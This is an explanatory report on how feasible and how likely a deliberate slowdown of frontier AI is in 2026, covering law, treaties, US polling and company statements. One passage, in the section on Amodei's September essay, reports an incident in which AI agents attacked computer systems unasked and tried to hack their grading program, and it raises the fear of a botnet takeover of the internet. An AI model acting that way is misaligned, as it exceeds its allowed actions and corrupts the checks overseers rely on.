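# How likely is a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI? Political feasibility, triggers and forecasts

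## What would count as a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI?

A deliberate slowdown is any measure people take in order to delay progress in frontier AI. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the work of building their successors. A shortage of chips or a failed experiment may set a company back by months, but it does not count because nobody chose the delay.

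Developers make a model in a training run, a long computation that uses data to adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. The largest runs occupy huge data centres for weeks or months. Compute is the amount of computation a run uses. People who draft AI rules often choose to cap compute because engineers can count it in arithmetic operations.

A slowdown is conceivable because so few organisations develop frontier AI that a government would have only a short list of firms to deal with. The four biggest laboratories, whose leaders Berkowitz (2026) named in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese developers are about seven months behind, by the estimate that Finke (2026) adopts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Even fewer companies supply the most important hardware. Nvidia designs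 most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Data centres also take months to build, and the quickest construction of a frontier facility that Finke cites took around four.

This concentration helps less than it seems to, because hardware is only one source of progress. Better data and algorithms also improve models, and they are much harder to count or to stop at a border. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point of that trend, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Much of the 2026 debate about slowing down concerns that process.

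### Who acts, and who can refuse

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone can stop a measure. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can defeat a resolution that all the other members support. Slowdowns differ considerably in how many veto points they have to pass, and those that are easiest to start tend to achieve the least.

A company can slow down alone if its leadership agrees and, in practice, its investors are patient. It could do so at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out, though competition and the prospect of selling shares to the public discourage it. US antitrust law does not stand in the way. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the relevant statute punishes agreements between competitors, and a company that pauses by itself has made no such agreement.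 But its rivals can carry on. Anthropic conceded, in a line that Felstead quotes, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that it thinks is missing.

Several companies can slow down together only if each one agrees, and such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they ordinarily condemn a pact between competitors to limit output without considering its justification. A joint pause is, on its face, a pact of this kind, because the companies would be promising not to develop and release products.

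Felstead tests the point on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, serious if they all sign a binding agreement, and somewhere in between if each contracts separately with a common auditor. The features that would let the companies trust one another (firm commitments, notices, penalties for defectors) are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

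How a court would rule is uncertain. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but notes that the Supreme Court once rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. ABC News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly in September that the company need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. His claim is more plausible for shared safety practices than for a shared limit on speed. The voluntary accord that six AI firms signed with President Trump the same month deals with safety practices; *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight.

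A single national government can bind every developer on its territory. A statute would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. In the United States, a statute must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. The president must then sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers must vote to override a veto. The president can issue an executive order alone, but only under powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Courts can block either. The companies have no formal vote, but they can lobby and sue.

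No government can pass laws for developers abroad, and this limits how much it will want to slow down its own. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. On this argument, how long a delay American politicians would accept depends on how fast Chinese developers move.

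If several governments act by agreement, each must consent and then follow its own constitutional process, which for a formal US treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Any state that can build frontier AI could weaken the agreement by staying out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats such a plan as a very complex form of arms control. The comparison seems fair, since each side would have to check that the others had stopped. According to ABC News, Amodei regards a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible agreement. Common testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Of the three, only the speed limit is clearly a slowdown, so the easiest agreement would do little to slow AI.

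Governments would also have to keep consenting. Finke imagines a treaty between the NATO states and China under which no party can switch off another's data centres, so signatories would comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose a short period because an outsider with enough chips might build a competing data centre in about that time.

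### A slower pace, a pause and a ban

People often quote support for one kind of slowdown as if it were support for another. In 2026 AI companies and their staff began to speak of "pacing", meaning slowing without stopping. A pause is a temporary stop to frontier training or research, with an end date or a condition for resuming. A pause imposed by law or treaty is usually called a moratorium. A permanent ban has no end date or condition for resuming.

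Amodei supports slowing frontier AI development but not pausing it. The September essay proposes pacing and adds that this does not mean halting training. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again urged the industry to slow down, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, did call for a pause. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Even this letter said that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

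A proposed ban can be conditional or permanent. In September 2025 the same institute published a statement, since signed by more than 134,000 people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all fields, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Because that ban is conditional, a signature is poor evidence that the signatory wants superintelligence never to exist. Some people do want a permanent ban, and Finke considers a treaty on those terms, with no condition for relaxing the limits. Under the general law of treaties, a state could then withdraw only in narrow circumstances or with the consent of all parties, so governments that expect to change their minds about AI would hesitate to sign.

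The name of a measure also says little about how much delay it buys. A cap on training compute sounds like a pause, but Finke assumes that AI would go on improving under one, even a cap below the level in common use, because data and algorithms would still get better. A waiting period (a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones) sounds much milder. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published model-based estimates for several of these measures on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

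| Measure | Median delay, by Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| A six-week postponement of one large training run, while other research continues | 2–3 days, until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks, until AI fully automates AI research |
| A 60–90 day waiting period | about 2 months, until AI fully automates AI research |

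These medians are very uncertain. The estimate for the longest waiting period also rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland suspects that the figure for the postponed training run is slightly too low. The ranking is still informative, because the only measure that actually stops a training run comes last.

Amodei, by contrast, calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both views can be right, because Lifland is measuring when dangerous AI arrives and Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets one company back against its rivals. Six weeks can be a large setback for a company even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

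### Feasible and likely

A slowdown is feasible if a coalition able to enact it could form, meaning that one can name everyone who could block it and describe circumstances in which they would all agree. Its likelihood is the probability that it happens by a stated date, which can be low even when a slowdown is feasible. In Felstead's view, for example, an act of Congress that obliged developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would be the cleanest legal solution but the least likely in the near term.

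A probability for "a slowdown" is nearly meaningless until somebody specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. Under a broad definition, a deliberate slowdown has already happened, since Anthropic chose in November 2026 to postpone a training run. Feasibility is also hard to assess because some of the people who judge whether a slowdown is feasible have the power to block one. When the head of a leading laboratory calls a pause infeasible, that statement itself makes a voluntary pause among the companies less feasible.

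Public opinion matters here mainly through salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes. Most Americans tell pollsters they dislike changing the clocks twice a year, but hardly any choose a senator on that basis. Politicians can safely ignore a large majority like this, sometimes for decades.

A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem, can end the neglect. After a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 workers in 1911, New York State rewrote its factory safety laws. Such an event can make a measure politically feasible within weeks, so a judgement of political feasibility needs a date, just as a forecast does.

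### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause; no laboratory pauses, as Felstead notes.
- **12 June 2026:** Anthropic shuts off two of its most advanced models for all customers after a US order to deny them to foreign nationals, an episode that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.
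- **28 July 2026:** Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of the leading AI companies.
- **12 September 2026:** Leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorse a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei announces Anthropic's training delay, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the same day, and a trial of a 14-day waiting period.

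## Does the public want AI slowed, and does it vote on the question?

A clear majority of Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but few of them choose a candidate on that basis. The majority goes back at least to August 2023, when 72% of voters in a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, preferred slowing AI development. Public Citizen, also a campaign group, lists that result with many later ones in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). It presents nearly all of them as demands for a crackdown, though not all the poll questions support that reading.

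Many pollsters ask only about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center reported on the largest sample in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov asked twice within a month for *The Economist*, and *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) gives the size of the second sample. Fox News also asked (*To AI or Not To AI?*, Bevan, 2026). The latest figures come from AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026) published them in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds details and interviews.

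Other pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed. Fox News did so in the poll that Balara (2025) described in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and Harris did so for Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) quotes part of the Harris wording.

Fewer polls ask about an outright pause or ban, and those that do tend to come from people who want one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, asked about a pause. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on a bill that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had lost a race for Congress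 after the AI industry made him a top target.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question, as reported | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, reported February 2026 | US voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly or at about the right pace? | 6 in 10 too quickly; 1 in 3 right pace | Bevan |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? ("Not sure" offered) | 63% too quickly; 19% right pace; 2% too slowly; 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
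| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancement moving too fast or too slowly? | 71% too fast; 2% too slowly | YouGov |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 65% too quickly; 22% right pace; 1% too slowly | YouGov |
| Poll for Bores's organisation, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Is AI moving too fast? | Half said yes | Gold |
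| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slowly | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Harris for Axios, May 2025 | 2,123 adults | Should companies "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", or move quickly despite mistakes? | 77% slowly; 23% quickly | Axios |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful; 2 in 10 rapid | Balara |
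| AIPI/YouGov, August 2023 | US voters | Preference for slowing down AI development | 72% slow down | Public Citizen |
| Ipsos, March 2026 | US adults | Does the development of AI need to slow down? | 66% agree | Public Citizen |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support | Public Citizen |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support; 25% oppose | Common Dreams |

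All the respondents live in the United States, so the table bears on an American law more directly than on an international accord.

### What the wording changes

People who answer "too fast" are mostly expressing a mood. They have not agreed to any measure, and they may not be thinking about frontier training at all. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who worried most about losing work to self-driving lorries, and a teacher in Utah who worried about children and privacy. The fear of extinction that drives many campaigners is much less common. In the second of its two polls, YouGov found that only 22% of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, while 50% disagreed.

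Public opinion is at least stable. Five of the six results on pace in the table lie between 60% and 71%, and the exception is the poll for Bores's group, which had an interest in a high number. But small changes to the question seem to affect the results. YouGov's figure fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks, between questions that it calls similar but not identical. If the two samples were about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three or four points.

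The undecided do not seem to be hidden supporters of a slowdown. Pew offered a "not sure" option, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so hardly anyone was undecided, yet the share choosing "too fast" was almost the same as Pew's. More people chose "about right" and "too slowly" instead. The polls are seven months apart and used different panels, so I would treat this evidence as tentative.

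Support rises to about eight in ten when pollsters offer only caution or speed. With no middle answer, people who are content with the present pace must choose one, and most seem to choose caution. The word "careful" also makes that answer easy to choose. Fox News ran the headline that voters want to "go slow", but a respondent can favour care and think the companies are already careful enough.

Most people still favor caution when pollsters mention China, at least in the wordings pollsters have tried. When Fox News gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason to move fast, only two in ten chose that option. In a July 2024 AIPI poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. However, AIPI described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries,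 which hardly anyone opposes. Neither pollster asked whether people would still favor caution if it let China take the lead. Support would probably be lower on that question, especially among Republicans, who were more likely than Democrats to tell AP-NORC that competing with other countries should be a priority.

The other drawbacks that pollsters have mentioned are mild. Harris mentioned delayed breakthroughs. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. People who already think AI is moving too fast would not mind a delay much. Asking about a lost job or a later cancer drug would be a harder test of support for a slowdown.

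The two questions about a pause drew 64% and 68% support, roughly the same as the questions about pace, which is odd because a pause is far more drastic. Perhaps many Americans really would accept one, but both questions included reassuring conditions. The Future of Life Institute's pause would last until developers had proved the technology safe, and the bill's pause would last until a new regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Data for Progress also asked about the pause and the ban together, so its 68% cannot show how many people would support either one alone.

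Support for a permanent ban looks weaker when respondents can choose a conditional halt instead. When the Future of Life Institute asked about "expert-level" AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, 17% of adults said nobody should ever develop it, while 40% wanted a halt until it was proven controllable and safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

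Comparisons between separate polls are rough because their dates and samples differ as well as their wording. Giving random halves of one sample different versions of a question better isolates the effect of wording. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them, although the two answers mean the same thing in practice. If people are as reluctant to "forbid" AI research, a poll about a "ban" may find less support than one about "not allowing" the same work.

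The majority is also divided over who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. Many people who like the idea of a national slowdown may therefore distrust the only institutions that could impose one.

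Agreement between the parties may be fragile too. In YouGov's poll of late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll of late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said much the same. The wider gap may be partly due to the change of pollster. Republican voters may also be starting to follow President Trump, who has argued against a slowdown because China would gain. If so, a bill that becomes a partisan fight could lose much of the Republican support that polls suggest it would have.

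### How much AI weighs at the ballot box

Gold reported that half of the registered voters surveyed in the poll for Bores's group said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last of 13 issues they said they cared about.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 fit that picture. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. AI's last place in the September ranking suggests that its own share was far smaller.

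Other polls can give a very different impression, because respondents can call any number of problems urgent. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. In an election, voters usually have one vote per office and must set some of their concerns aside.

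A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 70% of voters favour slowing AI, and that 3% of those voters rank AI as their top issue. Then 2.1% of all voters favour a slowdown and rank AI first, which is 6,300 people in a House race with 300,000 voters. Most of them may already prefer the candidate who agrees with them. If a third of them switch to that candidate from the rival, 2,100 votes move from one to the other and the margin changes by 4,200 votes, or 1.4 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race, and the effect disappears if both candidates take the same position.

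Raising the share who put AI first from 3% to 10% would more than triple the result, while raising support from 70% to 80% would barely change it. A campaign for a slowdown would therefore gain much more by persuading the existing majority to care about the issue than by enlarging that majority.

Broad but mild support often loses to a small group with more at stake. In April 2013 around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a Senate amendment to extend the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of gun control were more likely to contact their senators and to vote on that issue alone. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that when a policy spreads a small benefit over millions of people, each has little incentive to work for it, while the few who would bear a large cost have a strong incentive to organise.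 With AI, those few are mainly companies and investors, whose influence comes more from money than from votes, and they need to win at only one of the stages where a policy can be blocked.

Ambitious politicians have behaved as if they understood this. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (August 2026) reported that possible Democratic presidential candidates had avoided endorsing Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads a House bill for a moratorium on data centres, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting AI itself. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on data-centre construction in only three states. A few weeks later, 72% of Democrats in the Data for Progress poll supported the Sanders bill. Support at that level had not yet made the position feel safe to these politicians, or perhaps useful enough to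 justify making enemies.

### Why politicians might act anyway

The political scientist V. O. Key argued that politicians respond to latent opinion, meaning views that voters do not yet act on but might if something prompted them to. On this account, incumbents have reason to worry about public opinion on AI even though voters rank the issue low today. A senator who votes to block safety rules now may have to explain that vote after a disaster.

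Americans' feelings about AI have grown stronger. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. Anger is probably a better sign than worry of how much AI will matter to voters, because angry people are more likely to take part in politics. Quinnipiac (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up five points from a year earlier.

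Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level of 40%. The shift among adults under 30 is new, with the share rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Young adults vote less than their elders, particularly in midterms, so this shift will take time to show up in election results.

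AI has entered campaigns mainly through data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders described as prominent in major races before the midterms. Some candidates link them to frontier AI. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic House nomination in Michigan partly on local anger about data centres, called for a pause on both data-centre construction and model development, as Common Dreams reported. In late September, Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quoted Sanders's advice that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". The remark is evidence that the left of the party was pressing candidates to raise the issue and that most had not yet done so.

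Polls showing support for AI regulation are weaker evidence of support for a slowdown than campaigners claim. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* found that 81% of voters in toss-up House districts preferred regulatory guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A politician could satisfy most of these people with rules on deepfakes, chatbots for children or safety testing, none of which would have to delay a training run. Latent opinion may be more likely to produce such rules than a slowdown, because they address the public's worry and provoke less resistance from AI companies.

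Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. Labow reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Trump's approval on AI was 31%. A party that supported a slowdown could perhaps win some of the 39%, although they may not believe its promise.

Low salience also helps supporters of a slowdown, because few voters would punish a government for trying one. Only 8% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too slowly. About half of adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center, but they could keep using existing ones during a pause in frontier training. A president or congressional majority that wanted to slow AI would therefore start with public permission, and the main resistance would come from organised interests and fear of China.

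## Which AI researchers and companies want a slowdown?

AI researchers seem more divided than the public about how fast AI should progress. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues ran the best-known survey to ask them, contacting people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people. Asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, roughly 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Only about 5% chose "much slower".

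The question told respondents to assume that a change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the most common objection to slowing down, that rivals would carry on, yet a majority still did not favor a slowdown. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the same survey's finding that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would have consequences as serious as human extinction. The upper figure is well above the share who wanted slower progress, so some researchers who see this risk apparently accept it or doubt that delay would reduce it.

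These answers are three years old, and opinions may have changed since. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He said the situation is now totally different. Other researchers may have changed their minds for the same reason.

More recently, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reported interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Even if the 25 had been chosen at random,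 a sample this small would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. The researchers' concern about this risk also doesn't show that they want a slowdown.

### The staff letter of July 2026

The signatures on an open letter don't show how many people disagreed with it or never saw it, so a long list of names can come from a small minority of a field.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also mentions staff of two smaller developers, Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories. By 2 August the count had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). It is hard to work out what percentage of frontier AI employees signed, because Google and Meta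 alone employ well over 100,000 people, most of whom do not work on frontier models.

The signatories' seniority is more informative than their number. They include people who run the research that the letter raises concerns about: OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Amodei and several other Anthropic founders.

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need to slow AI development to gain time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated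 slowdown.

The signatories do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now, as Stan pointed out. The statement does not specify a speed limit, a danger threshold or a date, and it does not commit any company to anything. Somebody who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could sign it in good conscience as a precaution. Signing was probably not very risky, at least for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies officially endorsed the statement.

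Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists other company statements from that week, which favoured wide access to AI. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open weights, meaning models that anyone can download and run. On the day the staff letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for spreading "personal superintelligence" as widely as possible. A company could release the weights of older models and still go slowly with its newest without contradicting itself. But a developer cannot recall weights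 once they are public, and the closer open models are to the frontier, the more organisations a slowdown would have to cover. Meta's chief scientist had signed a letter in favour of a brake while its chief executive argued for broad access, so it is hard to say what Meta as a company wants.

### From Amodei's essay to the Security Council

Company leaders began to call for an actual slowdown in September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

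Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

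The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. The model is banking, where some regulators place supervisors inside the banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
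3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic promised to take only the first of the three steps on its own, and that step does not slow AI development. Evaluators can check whether a company is obeying a limit on the pace of development, but someone has to set that limit first. The delay would come from the other two steps, which depend on rivals and governments.

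Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei's assessment, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace the same day. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who signed the staff letter, had already named Hassabis in July among the leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down.

Endorsements like these have been a poor guide to behaviour. Musk signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, then announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies kept building larger models as fast as they could. Agreeing with an assessment in September 2026 did not commit anyone to a date or a speed. But the heads of competing companies had begun to say publicly that the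 pace itself was a problem, which makes it harder for any of them to call a speed limit absurd.

On 23 September the UN Security Council held a session on AI. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed four invited speakers: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models. Altman told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), and he and Amodei asked governments for safeguards.

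Their requests at the UN were milder than the warnings. Amodei asked for a ban on letting AI build biological weapons, common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do. He did not ask for a limit on the pace of AI development, though verification would be useful groundwork for one. Both men also asked the world to prevent the power of AI from ending up with one company or country. That aim may conflict with a slowdown, since the simplest limit to enforce is one that leaves frontier work to a few licensed firms. The American delegate rejected any pause at the same session.

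Six days later President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where six companies signed the voluntary safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, noting that the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Even on his reading, the accord includes only the part of the September plan that does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

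### Anthropic's steps in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development more generally. AI cannot yet improve itself in this way, building successor after successor without human help, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon and that any company would be unwise to try it.

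The proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each significantly more capable model, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The limit is meant to set a clear boundary where one is otherwise hard to draw, because companies have used AI for years on dull parts of the work, such as writing code that filters data.

Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version for each of its models that advances the frontier, and calls it an experiment. Its researchers can presumably keep working with the previous model in the meantime. The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of a training run, by at least six weeks.

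In the same essay, Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. This is the closest either essay comes to an unconditional promise, but it would mean more if he said what evidence would change his mind.

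### Would they slow down alone?

Anthropic wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days, but it will wait 14 days by itself. The difference is a rough measure of how much its willingness to wait depends on others. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, takes this to mean that Amodei will not accept the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. That seems right, although the September essay had offered no delay at all, so the 14 days is an increase.

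There is less evidence about what the other companies want. Their public statements can't show it, because a developer would call for rules that bind everyone whether it most wanted a general slowdown or most wanted to race while others slowed down. The difference matters a great deal for whether a voluntary agreement could hold. If two developers would both most like everyone to slow down, each needs only an assurance that the other has done so, and embedded evaluators might be enough to provide it. If each would most like to race while the other slows down, evaluators would only document the cheating, and only an authority that can impose penalties would help.

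A conditional pledge would be better evidence that a company wants a slowdown. The company could publicly promise to observe a 60-day wait, starting the day that named competitors make the same promise. It would lose nothing if they refused, and if they accepted, it would get the slowdown it says it wants, provided antitrust law allowed it. Schulman has similarly suggested that the laboratories start designing such mechanisms themselves.

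Some critics think companies shouldn't wait for rivals before slowing down. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He calculates that the 14-day wait would gain 84 days in total, on assumptions that favour Anthropic. These are that six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and that all progress stops during each wait. He compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

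The steps are also small by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year. But in that essay he looked to a coordinated strategy to provide the time, and he describes the 14-day wait as only a first small step. The longer wait would come from legislation.

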